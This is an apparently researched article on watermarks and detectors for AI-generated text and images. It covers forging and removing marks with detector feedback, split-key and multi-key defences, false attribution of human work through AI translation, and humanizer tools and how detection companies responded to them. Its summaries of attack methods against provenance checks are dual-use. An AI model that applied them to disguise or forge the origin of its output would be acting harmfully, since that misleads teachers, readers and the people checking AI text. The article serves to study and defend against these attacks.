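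Keeping a detector closed is therefore a weak protection against removal. It mostly inconveniences people who want to know where a text came from, while a student hiding a chatbot's work can have another model reword it. Access to a detector can help more when someone needs to keep the wording nearly intact, for example to pass off a polished speech. Replacing one word in ten without a detector removed only 1.5% of the single-key Gumbel-max marks. Access to the detector's verdict barely raised that figure, but access to word-level scores raised it to 72%.

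The answers were also fairly short. After rephrasing, the typical text in the two-key version of the experiment still had a p-value of about 0.03, which is far above the 0.001 needed for a positive result but lower than unmarked text would typically give. Because longer texts give stronger evidence, a whole dissertation reworded in the same way could still test positive. The results also don't show how well Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark withstands rewriting, because Milis and colleagues tested open models, and OpenAI released textGrain only days before they published.

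### Limits on queries, noise and monitoring

The simplest defence is to return a verdict without a score, which makes forgery through the detector about as unlikely as an ordinary false positive. But honest users, such as teachers, can then no longer tell a text that barely crossed the threshold from one with overwhelming evidence of a mark.

A daily query limit delays an attack in proportion to the number of queries the attack needs. The BOWS organisers started with a limit of 40 a day for each internet address, raised it to 5,000 in January 2006 and later cut it to 3,000. Westfeld's 100,000 queries per picture take just over a month at 3,000 a day and would take nearly seven years at 40. Even Pang and colleagues' removal of a green-list mark from 200 tokens would take 12 days at 40 a day.

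An attacker who rephrases a text and checks the detector's verdict needs only one query per attempt. A limit of 40 queries a day would annoy a newspaper with many documents to check, but it gives an attacker plenty of attempts on a single essay, or on a short program with 10 to 30 places for the mark. Rate limits can prevent near-invisible removal from images and most score-guided forgery, but they do little against rephrasing, the most common way of removing a text watermark. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, so Pang and colleagues recommend verifying users' identities too.

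A service can also watch for the many slightly different versions of one item, with scores unusually close to the threshold, that attackers tend to submit. Quiring and colleagues describe detectors that do this. They also tried a detector that answers at random unless a picture resembles a normal variation of the original, such as a compressed or brightened copy. In tests on 50 pictures, the attack failed over a middle range of settings, but a looser setting let it through and a tighter one risked giving honest users random answers. This defence would do little for text, because a reworded essay looks like any other essay.

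Monitoring also requires access to the texts people submit. *VOW* proposes a detector that checks a text without revealing its content to the service, which would suit a lawyer or journalist with a confidential document. But the service then couldn't tell when 50 queries are versions of the same essay.

A detector can also add random noise to its score, so that an attacker learns little from small changes in it. An attacker could normally cancel the noise by submitting the same text many times and averaging the scores. Pang and colleagues prevented this by computing the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same score. On the green-list watermark, this lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2% and cut successful forgery to zero. An attacker who changes several words at a time could still learn something, but would need many more queries.

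Adding noise to the detector's feedback does much less to prevent removal. An attacker who gets scrambled feedback is in effect choosing words at random, which weakens the mark anyway. Something similar had already happened in the BOWS contest. In Westfeld's first attempt, the detector's boundary was so irregular that, for 308 of the 4,096 picture components tested, either increasing or decreasing the component removed the mark. Westfeld suspected that the detector had randomised its boundary, changed tactics and still succeeded.

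### Signatures that anyone can check

A company creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Signed metadata works this way. Researchers have tried to build such a signature into the wording itself, so that it stays with the text when someone copies it. A public detector would then not help a forger, because the key that checks signatures cannot create them.

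A signature depends on every part of what was signed. Pang and colleagues note that a single edit can invalidate it, so the marks that are hardest to forge are also the easiest to remove. Milis and colleagues describe two approaches by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues. One can detect the mark only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives. The other is impractical to build for text that leaves the model little choice of words. No scheme yet is resistant to editing, fast and publicly verifiable.

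Using separate keys to make and check a watermark does not by itself prevent removal. Miller's *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* examined two early schemes of this kind for media files. In both, someone with only the public detector could search for the closest version of a marked file that the detector would not recognise as marked. In one example, the resulting file was closer to the original than the watermarked file was. Miller speculated that some future design might resist such searches even with every key public, but knew of none that did.

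A zero-knowledge proof lets a detector prove its result without revealing the key, but the user still learns whether the mark is present. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* points out that this answer alone lets an attacker use the detector as an oracle.

### One public key and one private key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves some risk. The company watermarks each text with two keys, choosing one at random for each token. It publishes a detector that uses one key, and it keeps the other key private. The idea of publishing part of a key dates to 1997 research on video watermarks.

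An untouched watermarked text should score about equally well on both keys. An attacker who follows the public detector's feedback changes the public score more than the private one, because the private key's scores are invisible. The company can therefore look for a gap:

T = S_pub − S_priv

S_pub and S_priv are the text's total scores under the public and private keys. A strongly negative T suggests that someone removed the public mark, and a strongly positive T suggests that someone forged it.

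In an untampered text, each token's difference between the two scores is as likely to be positive as negative. To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the company therefore flips the signs of these differences at random 50,000 times and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in fewer than about one in 1,000 trials, the company treats the text as tampered with.

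The company first tests the text with both keys combined. This combined test is more sensitive than the public detector. If it finds no watermark, the company checks for signs of removal, and if it finds one, the company checks for signs of forgery. An unmarked text can therefore produce a false positive in either test, and the overall rate is about two in 1,000. Half of these errors would wrongly suggest that a writer had removed a watermark from text they wrote themselves.

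Splitting the key also weakens the public detector. In the experiments it missed 9% of untouched watermarked answers, compared with 1.7% for the combined test. The gap was much wider on the first 100 tokens of an answer, where the public detector recognised only 25% of the marks and the combined test 58%.

Milis and colleagues then attacked the split watermark. The table shows how often attacks fooled the public detector and how often they also got past the company's private tests. The "adapting" attacker knows about those tests and tries to avoid leaving a suspicious gap. Its figures are from the most successful of three settings.

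| Attack | Access | Fooled the public detector | Also passed the private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | No detector | 92% | 81% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Word-level scores | 100% | 63% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Word-level scores, adapting | 100% | 99% |
| Removal by replacing up to 20% of words | No detector | 63% | 26% |
| Removal by replacing up to 20% of words | Word-level scores | 100% | 3% |
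| Removal by replacing up to 20% of words | Word-level scores, adapting | 100% | 31% |
| Forgery by replacing up to 20% of words | Word-level scores | 99% | 19% |
| Forgery by replacing up to 20% of words | Word-level scores, adapting | 100% | 45% |

Attackers who simply followed the public detector often did worse than those without it. When they replaced up to a fifth of the words, their texts got past the public detector almost every time, but the private tests caught nearly all of them. Following the detector helped only with lighter edits. Replacing one word in ten got 32% of texts past every test, compared with 7% without the detector.

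Attackers who adapted undid much of this protection. With the right setting, rephrasing removed the mark from 99% of texts, compared with 81% without a detector, and distorted them hardly any more. A forger who adapted got 45% of human-written texts past both private tests. Milis and colleagues describe the remaining risk as "real but bounded". That is fair for removal, because rewriting already works well without a detector, but it understates the risk of forgery, because almost none of the forged texts would have passed without one.

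The adapting attackers in the table could see word-level scores. Their attack needs at least a p-value for the whole text, so a company could block it by returning only verdicts. Milis and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only verdicts and could replace up to 40% of the words. Those who stopped editing as soon as the public detector no longer flagged the text evaded it on 99% of texts, with less than half the distortion of blind editing. But these texts fall only just below the public threshold, and the private key can usually still detect the watermark, so only 10% passed the combined test. Attackers who kept editing after the verdict changed got up to 68% of texts past the combined test, but blind attackers who used the whole allowance got 75% past it.

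The tampering test caught none of these verdict-guided attacks, because blind word choices weaken both halves of the watermark equally. It cannot detect ordinary rephrasing for the same reason. Milis and colleagues tried making the public half more fragile, so that any heavy editing would create a gap between the two halves, but this hurt watermark detection more than it improved the tampering test.

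Only the company, and any organisation it trusts with the private key, can run the stronger tests. Members of the public have to rely on the public detector, and forgers who could see its word-level scores got the result they wanted from it almost every time. A split-key detector is therefore much safer if it gives the public only a verdict. Forgery that doesn't need a detector remains possible either way.

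## How a person's own work can come to carry an AI mark

A watermark test with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 can still lead a teacher or an editor to suspect the wrong person, because the calculated rate covers only chance matches, in which a writer with no connection to the key happens to choose the words it favours. The rate doesn't include forged marks, or the real marks carried by human work that an AI system has translated or reworded.

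These cases could easily outnumber the chance matches. Suppose a university tests 100,000 essays that students researched and drafted themselves, and 1% of the students had a watermarked chatbot translate their drafts into English. Chance would produce about three positive results, while translation could produce up to 1,000.

### Translating, proofreading and converting

According to Anthropic, its key can only show how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The watermark applies to words Claude chooses, so its effect on human work depends on the task. When Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark even though the argument and evidence are the author's. When Claude only corrects grammar and punctuation, it mostly copies the author's words, and there may be too few corrections for the mark to register.

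Length matters as well. In the green-list example from earlier, the model's own prose had 80 green words in 200, when chance would give 50. If the model chose only a share f of the words in a text of n words, the expected score is

z = 0.346 × f × √n

| Share of words the model chose | Length at which half of such texts pass z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 130 words |
| 50% | 530 words |
| 20% | 3,300 words |
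| 5% | 53,000 words |

A light AI proofread would leave no detectable mark on an essay but might leave one on a book. Asking an AI to make the prose sound more natural might change one word in five, which could leave a detectable mark on a long essay. The length needed for detection will differ for Claude, because its watermark works differently and a correction usually leaves less choice of words than fresh prose does.

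The main concern in early press coverage was light editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a release could stamp it with an AI signature. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) objected that the law exempts proofreading. Anthropic published its explanation a day later. If that explanation is right, a release that Claude translated could still carry the mark, but a one-page release that Claude only tidied is much less likely to.

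Anthropic attaches signed metadata to supported files that Claude generates or processes, and notes that people often have Claude convert files whose content came from elsewhere. A drawing that Claude only converted can therefore carry a signature just as valid as the one on a drawing that Claude made from scratch.

The person under suspicion may not have used Claude. An editor, co-author or translator may have, and the watermark contains no information about the user. Claude's output also carries the watermark when customers get it through cloud services such as AWS, so text from translation or editing software may be watermarked even if the person using it doesn't know it runs on Claude.

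People writing in a second language are probably more likely than others to get an AI mark on their own work through honest use of AI, because they have the most reason to ask for a translation or a thorough polish. Chance matches do not depend on who is writing.

In *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026), Earp and three colleagues argue that even perfect detection might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. For example, someone who took every idea from Claude but wrote the argument in their own words would probably test negative.

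### Learning a watermark from published text

The previous section described forgers who had a detector's help. A chatbot's published answers can be enough without one.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed how to forge a text watermark in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), before they knew of any company that watermarked its chatbot's text. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked open model and compared its word choices with those of an ordinary model. A word that follows a particular phrase unusually often in the watermarked text is probably on the green list, the set of words the watermark favours after that phrase. They then had another model favour those words when writing new text.

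More than 80% of the forgeries were of good quality and tested positive at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. The attackers had neither the key nor a detector, and the answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. Forgery also worked at least 74% of the time when the attackers reworded an existing unmarked text. Someone could reword a human author's article this way to make it look like a chatbot's. The forged copy would differ in wording from the original, though, so the author could show the earlier version.

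Newer forgery methods need far fewer samples. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate against one watermark after training on 100 pairs of texts, compared with 6% for an older method trained on 10,000. *DITTO* (2025) trained a model on watermarked output and forged SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, about as convincingly as the real model produces it. The tests used laboratory versions, so Claude's watermark may be easier or harder to learn.

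A watermark could also spread without anyone forging it. *TANGO* (2026) notes that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can learn to reproduce the mark. If a company trained its chatbot on Claude's answers, that chatbot's users might unknowingly produce text that tests as Claude's.

### Changing what marked text says

The easiest way to forge a watermarked text is to take a model's watermarked answer, change a few important words and present the result as the model's. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 alter fewer than three words per sentence to make watermarked text false or reverse its meaning. The green-list detector still classed 94% of the altered texts as watermarked at a threshold of z = 4. In one example, the edits changed Alan Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his nationality from British to American.

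The mark survives small edits because, in a simple green list, changing one word affects the colour of only that word and the next. Three changes in the 200-word example redraw six colours, which removes about one green word on average and lowers the score from 4.9 to about 4.8. A watermark designed to survive a student's light rewording will also survive an inserted "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

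An attacker can transfer a watermark from one image to an unrelated picture. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two research watermarks, hide a pattern in that starting noise, and their detectors estimate the noise from the finished picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes how an attacker can change an ordinary picture imperceptibly until its estimated noise resembles that of a marked one. In tests reported in *PP-Mark* (2026), the detectors accepted these forgeries about 95% of the time for Tree-Ring and every time for Gaussian Shading, at a false positive rate of 1%.

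*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports copying marks from a single marked picture without access to the watermarking method. These results do not give a success rate for Google's SynthID. A copied mark on a genuine news photograph could do more damage than a style-based detector's false positive, because people expect watermark tests to be almost error-free.

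### Traces that a forger leaves

A forger who learns a watermark from samples learns which words are green more accurately in common phrases than in rare ones, because the samples contain more examples of common phrases. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference in a test that the provider can run on text that has already tested positive for the watermark. The test measures whether green words appear more often in common phrases.

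Genuine watermarked text can also show a link between colour and phrase frequency, because the watermark has little effect where only one word fits, and such phrases tend to be common. To allow for this, the provider has its own model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, then compares the strength of the link in the new text and the suspect text.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught between 16% and 62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, depending on the forging method and the watermark's settings. At 1,000 tokens it caught 37% to 93%, and at 3,000 at least 91%. Gloaguen and colleagues reached the longer lengths by joining shorter texts, so the test suits a batch of forged posts from one source better than a single essay. They warn that a forger who adapts while learning the watermark might avoid leaving the traces the test detects. Because the test detects imitated watermarks,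 it offers little protection when someone changes a few words of a genuine answer.

### Several keys instead of one

A provider can also make the watermark harder to imitate. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several keys and picking one at random for each answer. The detector checks for every key and accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one. A forger who learns from many answers picks up a mixture of the keys, so the detector tends to find two or more in the forged text.

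Suppose a forged text triggers each of r keys independently with probability p. The probability that it triggers exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1)

The forger's chance of success is highest when p = 1/r, which gives 42% with four keys. Collecting more samples does not raise that limit, as long as the forger cannot tell which key marked which sample. Aremu and colleagues tested the idea on green-list watermarks and on Tree-Ring.

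| Measure | One key | Four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Text forged by estimating the word lists | 64–87% succeed | 15–26% succeed |
| Text forged by training a model on marked output | 74–82% succeed | 1–6% succeed |
| Images forged by averaging marked pictures | 100% succeed | 2% succeed |
| Genuine marked text that the detector misses | 0% | 3% |

Using several keys protects less well if the forger can sort the samples by key. When the samples were labelled by key, forgery succeeded up to 65% of the time. Forgers who had to sort the samples themselves reached 62% against a watermark with one fixed green list, and 45% against one whose lists depend on the context. Using several keys also does not stop someone from editing a genuine AI answer or copying the mark from a single picture.

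Honest users can also trigger two keys by combining passages from several answers. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector report "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of accusing anyone of forgery.

### Hard to remove or hard to forge

Using more preceding words to determine each green list makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove. With one preceding word and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are at most 50,000 lists to learn, and changing a word affects only its own colour and the next word's. With three preceding words, there are more than 100 trillion possible combinations, but each change affects four colours.

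Jovanović and colleagues found that a watermark combining three preceding words was harder to forge than other designs but easier to remove by paraphrasing. They forged it in 54% to 77% of attempts, compared with 79% to 97% for the other designs. Ordinary paraphrasing removed it from 71% to 92% of long texts, compared with at most 38% for the three other designs they tested for removal.

A watermark that is easy to learn can be vulnerable to removal as well as forgery, so a provider may not be able to choose protection against one over the other. An attacker who has learned which words the watermark favours, called green words, can avoid them as easily as use them. For the design that best resisted paraphrasing, knowing these words raised the removal rate from at most 3% to between 76% and 90%.

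In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a robust and a fragile watermark in the same words. The robust mark depends on only one preceding token, so it survives most edits. The fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so one changed word disrupts it from that point on. If a detector finds both marks, the text is intact, but if it finds only the robust one, someone has altered the text.

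Feng and colleagues tested the paired marks on texts in which a model had reversed the sentiment or 5% to 10% of the tokens had changed. At a 1% false alarm rate, the pair identified 89.5% to 100% of these texts as altered. No single watermark exceeded 23.1%, and SynthID-Text reached at most 13%. The pair was sometimes worse than the best single watermark at tracing paraphrased text, and it can miss a change in the last few words because little text follows it. The researchers expect forged text to show up as altered too, since the fragile mark is harder to learn, but they did not test this.

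An "altered" verdict is also weak evidence of motive, because a person who corrects a typo in a letter Claude drafted would get one. Digital signatures inside the text can fail even when nobody has edited it. In Feng and colleagues' test of one such scheme, 91.1% of unedited texts failed verification because software split the finished text into different tokens from those the model had produced.

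### What a provider could testify

Suppose a provider's detector gives an essay a score that only one in a million unmarked texts would reach, and the provider has checked that rate on real human writing. A witness for the provider could truthfully say that the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, and that the provider's model probably contributed to the wording at some stage.

A watermark in an essay does not prove that an AI model composed it. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The mark alone also does not show who used the model, whether the ideas came from a person, or whether anyone changed the text afterwards. Failing to find a mark does not prove that a human wrote the essay, since the text might be too short or too heavily reworded for detection, or another company's model might have written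 it.

The witness would also have to allow for forgery, which is more plausible the more someone stood to gain from it. Few people would bother to forge a watermark on a first-year essay, so translation or heavy editing is a much more likely explanation for a mark there. Forgery is a more serious possibility for a scandalous quotation attributed to a chatbot or a photograph that embarrasses a government. A quotation would usually be too short for Gloaguen and colleagues' test to determine whether its watermark was forged.

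A student whose essay Claude translated can show the university the original-language draft, and the university can then decide whether its rules allowed the translation.

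## Rewriting tools and the contest with style-based detectors

Paraphrasing weakens watermarks and can also hide AI text from style-based detectors. Companies sell software called humanizers, which rewrite text so that these detectors classify it as human. The main customers are students and marketers who publish AI-written blog posts in bulk. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero surveyed 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for their employer, Pangram. Some were language models instructed to write like a person, and others mostly replaced words with synonyms. Two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanizers.

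Detection companies and humanizer developers repeatedly adapt to each other. A company trains a classifier on human and AI text, and the classifier learns which wording is more common in AI text. Humanizers rewrite text to use less of that wording. The company then adds humanized samples to its training data and releases an update, and the developers adjust their software until its output passes again.

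### A detector's score as a training signal

Developers can use a detector's scores to train a language model to write text that the detector rates as more human. The method resembles one that chatbot companies already use, in which they ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to write more like the preferred one. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used a detector in place of the people. They had Llama 2, an open model, write two continuations of each opening, and marked the one with the more human score as preferred. They also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, because a model trained only on the score can end up writing nonsense.

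Training a language model for less than a day to evade OpenAI's 2019 detector cut the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 and barely reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. When the researchers allowed a larger loss in that ability, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than real human text.

Some of the evasion carried over to detectors not used in training. Originality.AI's AUROC on the same model fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Three other commercial detectors changed little, but they were much weaker on this model's text from the start. A company that hides its detector's scores may therefore still be vulnerable if the detector resembles an open one. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) tried the same approach with Llama and Gemma models, and detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending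 on the model and the kind of text.

A yes-or-no verdict gives a weaker signal, but it still shows which texts passed. Masrour and colleagues collected humanized texts that their own detector had passed as human and trained a new humanizer on those alone. The detector still caught 93.2% of the new humanizer's output at its default threshold, which the researchers attribute to the variety of humanized text in the detector's training data. They tried only one round, though, and a commercial developer could repeat the process after every update.

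### Training the detector and the rewriter together

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, ran the whole loop inside one laboratory. Their system has two language models, a detector and a paraphraser. The paraphraser rewords AI text and earns a reward when the detector rates the result as human. The detector then trains on human text, the original AI text and the reworded AI text, and the two models take turns until neither improves. The detector tries to minimise

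loss = −log D(human) − λ × [log(1 − D(AI)) + log(1 − D(reworded AI))]

D is the detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the text, and each term is an average over many texts. The first term grows when D is low for human writing, and the other two grow when D is high for AI writing. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, so a larger λ makes the detector more likely to label any text as AI, including human writing.

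RADAR's AUROC was 31.64% higher than the best existing detector's on text reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in its training. It has done badly on later text. Masrour and colleagues found that RADAR flagged 52% of human student essays at its default threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human essays, it caught 5% of humanized AI essays, no better than chance. Hu and colleagues trained RADAR against a single paraphraser and on open models from before mid-2023, so these results are better evidence that a detector goes out of date than that the method cannot work.

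*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and Anish, 2025) found limits to standard adversarial training, in which a detector learns from altered examples. Its alternative converts a text to a standard form and measures how much the text had to change, which the classifier uses as evidence of tampering. This should work best on odd characters and misspellings, because a fluent rewrite contains little to correct.

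### RAID and its successors

Developers usually tested detectors on their own data, which made their claims hard to compare. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built a shared benchmark of more than six million texts from 11 language models, covering eight kinds of writing and 11 ways of altering a text to evade detection. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the detector and could not query it. The researchers set each of 12 detectors to flag 5% of human texts and measured how much AI text it caught. These are four of the results:

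| Detector | Unaltered AI text | Paraphrased | Some words swapped for synonyms | Some letters swapped for look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.AI | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

No alteration worked against every detector, and paraphrasing made Originality.AI more accurate. Dugan and colleagues suggest that an alteration can accidentally make a text more like a detector's training data. An attacker in 2024 who did not know which detector a teacher used could therefore have made a text easier to detect by altering it.

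These figures describe detectors and models that companies have since replaced. Dugan and colleagues also expected developers to tune their detectors to the RAID benchmark, after which its scores would overstate their accuracy. Masrour and colleagues added some of RAID's public training data to their own, then reported detecting 93% of its paraphrased texts and 97% of those altered with synonyms. Those scores do not show how the detector would handle alterations absent from its training data.

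RAID's paraphraser was a research model, and newer benchmarks use tools closer to those students buy. *Triospect* (2026) introduced Humanize-16K, a benchmark made with three commercial humanizers. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), an open model with only 1.5 billion parameters rewrote ChatGPT's answers twice, the second time aggressively. Evasion was "consistent but incomplete", and on one of the two datasets no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857. Because the rewriting model was so small, a commercial humanizer could well evade detection better.

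### AI-polished abstracts and humanized ones

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026 by Jonathan Karr and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, compares the results of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, before and after text is run through a commercial humanizer. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make three versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with access to the full article, and one newly written from the article. They ran every text through both detectors, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag, then put every text through the humanizer and ran the detectors again.

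| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent originals, which may be correct, varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the gap between fields, because neither detector flagged any of the older theology or political science abstracts.

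Karr and colleagues conclude that authors who use AI editing honestly run a higher risk of punishment than those who try to evade detection. Pangram is likely to flag an abstract that an author polished with AI and did not disguise, but it almost never flags one written entirely by AI and then run through a humanizer.

The two rates measure different kinds of error, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Polished abstracts count as human work in the first rate, where flags are counted as harm, but as AI text in the second, where misses are counted across these and the other AI versions. The humanizer also hid polished abstracts almost as well as new ones, with 3% to 4% of the polished ones still flagged. The experiment therefore shows that people who use a humanizer, whatever their reasons, have an advantage over people who don't.

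Detectors still flag people who submit unaltered AI writing more often than people who only use AI to polish their own. But if enough writers of wholly AI-made abstracts used a humanizer, detectors would flag them less often, on average, than honest polishers. With Pangram, the share needed is about 18% on the 2023–25 figures and about 34% on the older abstracts. With GPTZero, it is between 45% and 58%. These estimates assume that the humanizer hides new abstracts as well as it hides the three versions combined.

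The polishing was also heavier than a grammar check. The prompt told Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. Many courses would not allow this kind of polishing. Published abstracts are short and formal, so rates might differ for student essays. They might also differ for other humanizers or writing models. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2, which Pangram has since replaced. They did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their original meaning.

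### What a humanizer does to the facts

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True*, checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved the numbers, names and quoted phrases in AI-written texts. They used a program to search for these details in the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which runs all 11 tools on the same 33 texts. Twenty of the texts contained at least one such detail. Depending on the tool, at least one detail was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of those 20.

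Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, and many of these were harmless. Nine of the 15 quoted phrases were not reported speech but text such as a sample sentence for asking a manager for a promotion. The other six were statements by named people, where any rewording makes the quotation false. The 11 tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the documents, and ten of them did so in at least a fifth. The sample is small, and AI systems, not people, checked the program's accuracy.

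Humanizers can also do more visible damage. Masrour and colleagues found that some of the worst tools inserted invented citations and strings of question marks. Asked to choose the more fluent of an original and its humanized version, GPT-4o chose the humanized one 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. Pangram (2025) describes a student essay that mentioned "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." A student who submits humanized text may therefore evade the detector but still give the teacher evidence that can be checked without it, such as a false quotation.

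Wang and colleagues found a weak tendency for the tools that evaded detection best to do more damage to the text, but it could have been chance. An open humanizer that they ran on fact-heavy government prose kept at least 97% of numbers and names, although it reworded most quotations against its own instructions.

### How the detection companies responded

Turnitin added detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and of humanized text in August 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). Turnitin (2025) calls humanizers "bypassers" in its announcement. Humanizer detection covers only English, and Turnitin will not name the tools it can detect, because a list would help students avoid those tools. Its public guide gives no separate detection rate or false positive rate for humanized text.

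The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that the highlighting in reports would look the same after the software began checking for humanizing, and that they would have to resubmit any essay processed before 27 August 2025 to have it checked. The same essay could therefore have passed in June and scored highly in September. A flagged student also cannot tell from the report whether ordinary AI wording or signs of rewriting triggered the flag.

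Pangram's results show the advantage shifting between detectors and humanizers. In August 2025, Pangram reported catching more than 90% of the output of each of 20 humanizers and paraphrasers. The rate was 90.3% for one made by the company whose tool Karr and colleagues later used. In their test, Pangram caught under 4% of that tool's output. When Pangram released version 3.3, it said the new version caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as its predecessor, which means the predecessor had caught at most half of them. By October 2026, the humanizer from the company whose tool Karr and colleagues had used was the least successful of the 11 on the leaderboard. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average human probability of 0.13.

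The tests used different texts, settings and detectors, so the sizes of these swings are approximate. But within about 14 months, the humanizer seems to have gone from mostly detected to nearly undetected and back to mostly detected. Nine of the other ten tools on the October leaderboard still got average human probabilities between 0.60 and 0.96. An average over seven detectors could hide one that performs much better than the others.

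In an independent test in 2025, the economists Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, Originality.AI missed about 5% of them and up to 21% of the short ones, and GPTZero missed half or more in most genres. They expected the rankings to change and proposed regular published audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

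Pangram's figures for its newest version, Pangram 4, are the best available sign that retraining has restored detection. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes them: the detector catches 98.83% of text from 13 commercial humanizers and wrongly flags 0.0041% of a million samples of English web text. Both are the company's own measurements, and the second doesn't show how often Pangram 4 wrongly flags student essays, which differ from web pages.

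The 2026 test that reports both detection and false-positive rates on matched texts left out commercial detectors. Wang and colleagues had AI models restyle 92 passages by US federal agencies, then ran the results through the open humanizer. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the human originals, four open detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the humanized versions. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options and had no special training for this task, did best at 57%. At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

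### What a more suspicious detector costs honest writers

Masrour and colleagues measured what retraining cost their detector. The first version had seen no humanized text, and the second had seen a small amount from the eight most fluent tools. Both caught every unaltered AI essay. At the default threshold, the results otherwise looked like this:

| Training data | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
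|---|---|---|
| No humanized text | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| Humanized text from the eight most fluent tools | 97.5% | 3.4% |
| Humanized text from all the tools | 98.9% | 6.0% |

If students humanized a quarter of the 1,200 AI-made essays in the earlier example of 10,000, the retrained detector would catch about 73 more AI essays than the old one and wrongly flag about 275 more human ones. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 98% to 80%. Even if students humanized all 1,200, the retrained detector would catch about 293 more, roughly one for each additional human essay it wrongly flagged.

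Most of the jump from 73% to 97% came from flagging text more readily, not from better detection. When Masrour and colleagues set the old and new versions to each flag 5% of human essays, the old one caught 95.7% of humanized text and the new one caught 98.3%.

Pangram says it has internal models that detect humanized text almost perfectly, but does not release them because they flag more human writing as AI. Karr and colleagues also asked GPT-5 Nano to judge their abstracts. It still flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized AI versions, but it also flagged 47% of the originals, which were written in 2013–15, before chatbots could write abstracts.

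The extra false positives may fall more heavily on people writing in a second language. Humanizers replace common words with slightly wrong synonyms and add grammatical slips, and these writers make similar mistakes. Pangram warns teachers about this overlap when they look for odd synonyms by eye. A classifier trained on humanized text could also learn to treat such mistakes as signs of AI writing. English learners wrote about two in five of the essays in the collections that Masrour and colleagues tested on, but the researchers do not give a separate false positive rate for them.

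### Where AI-assisted text belongs

Developers who retrain a detector must also decide how to label AI-assisted text, in which the ideas or draft came from a person and AI changed some of the wording. Masrour and colleagues put both human and AI essays through the humanizers and labelled the reworded human essays "human", to teach the detector to give the same answer before and after rewording. If those essays were labelled "AI", the detector would learn to treat any trace of a rewriting tool as a sign of AI authorship, and would flag people who had used one to tidy their own prose.

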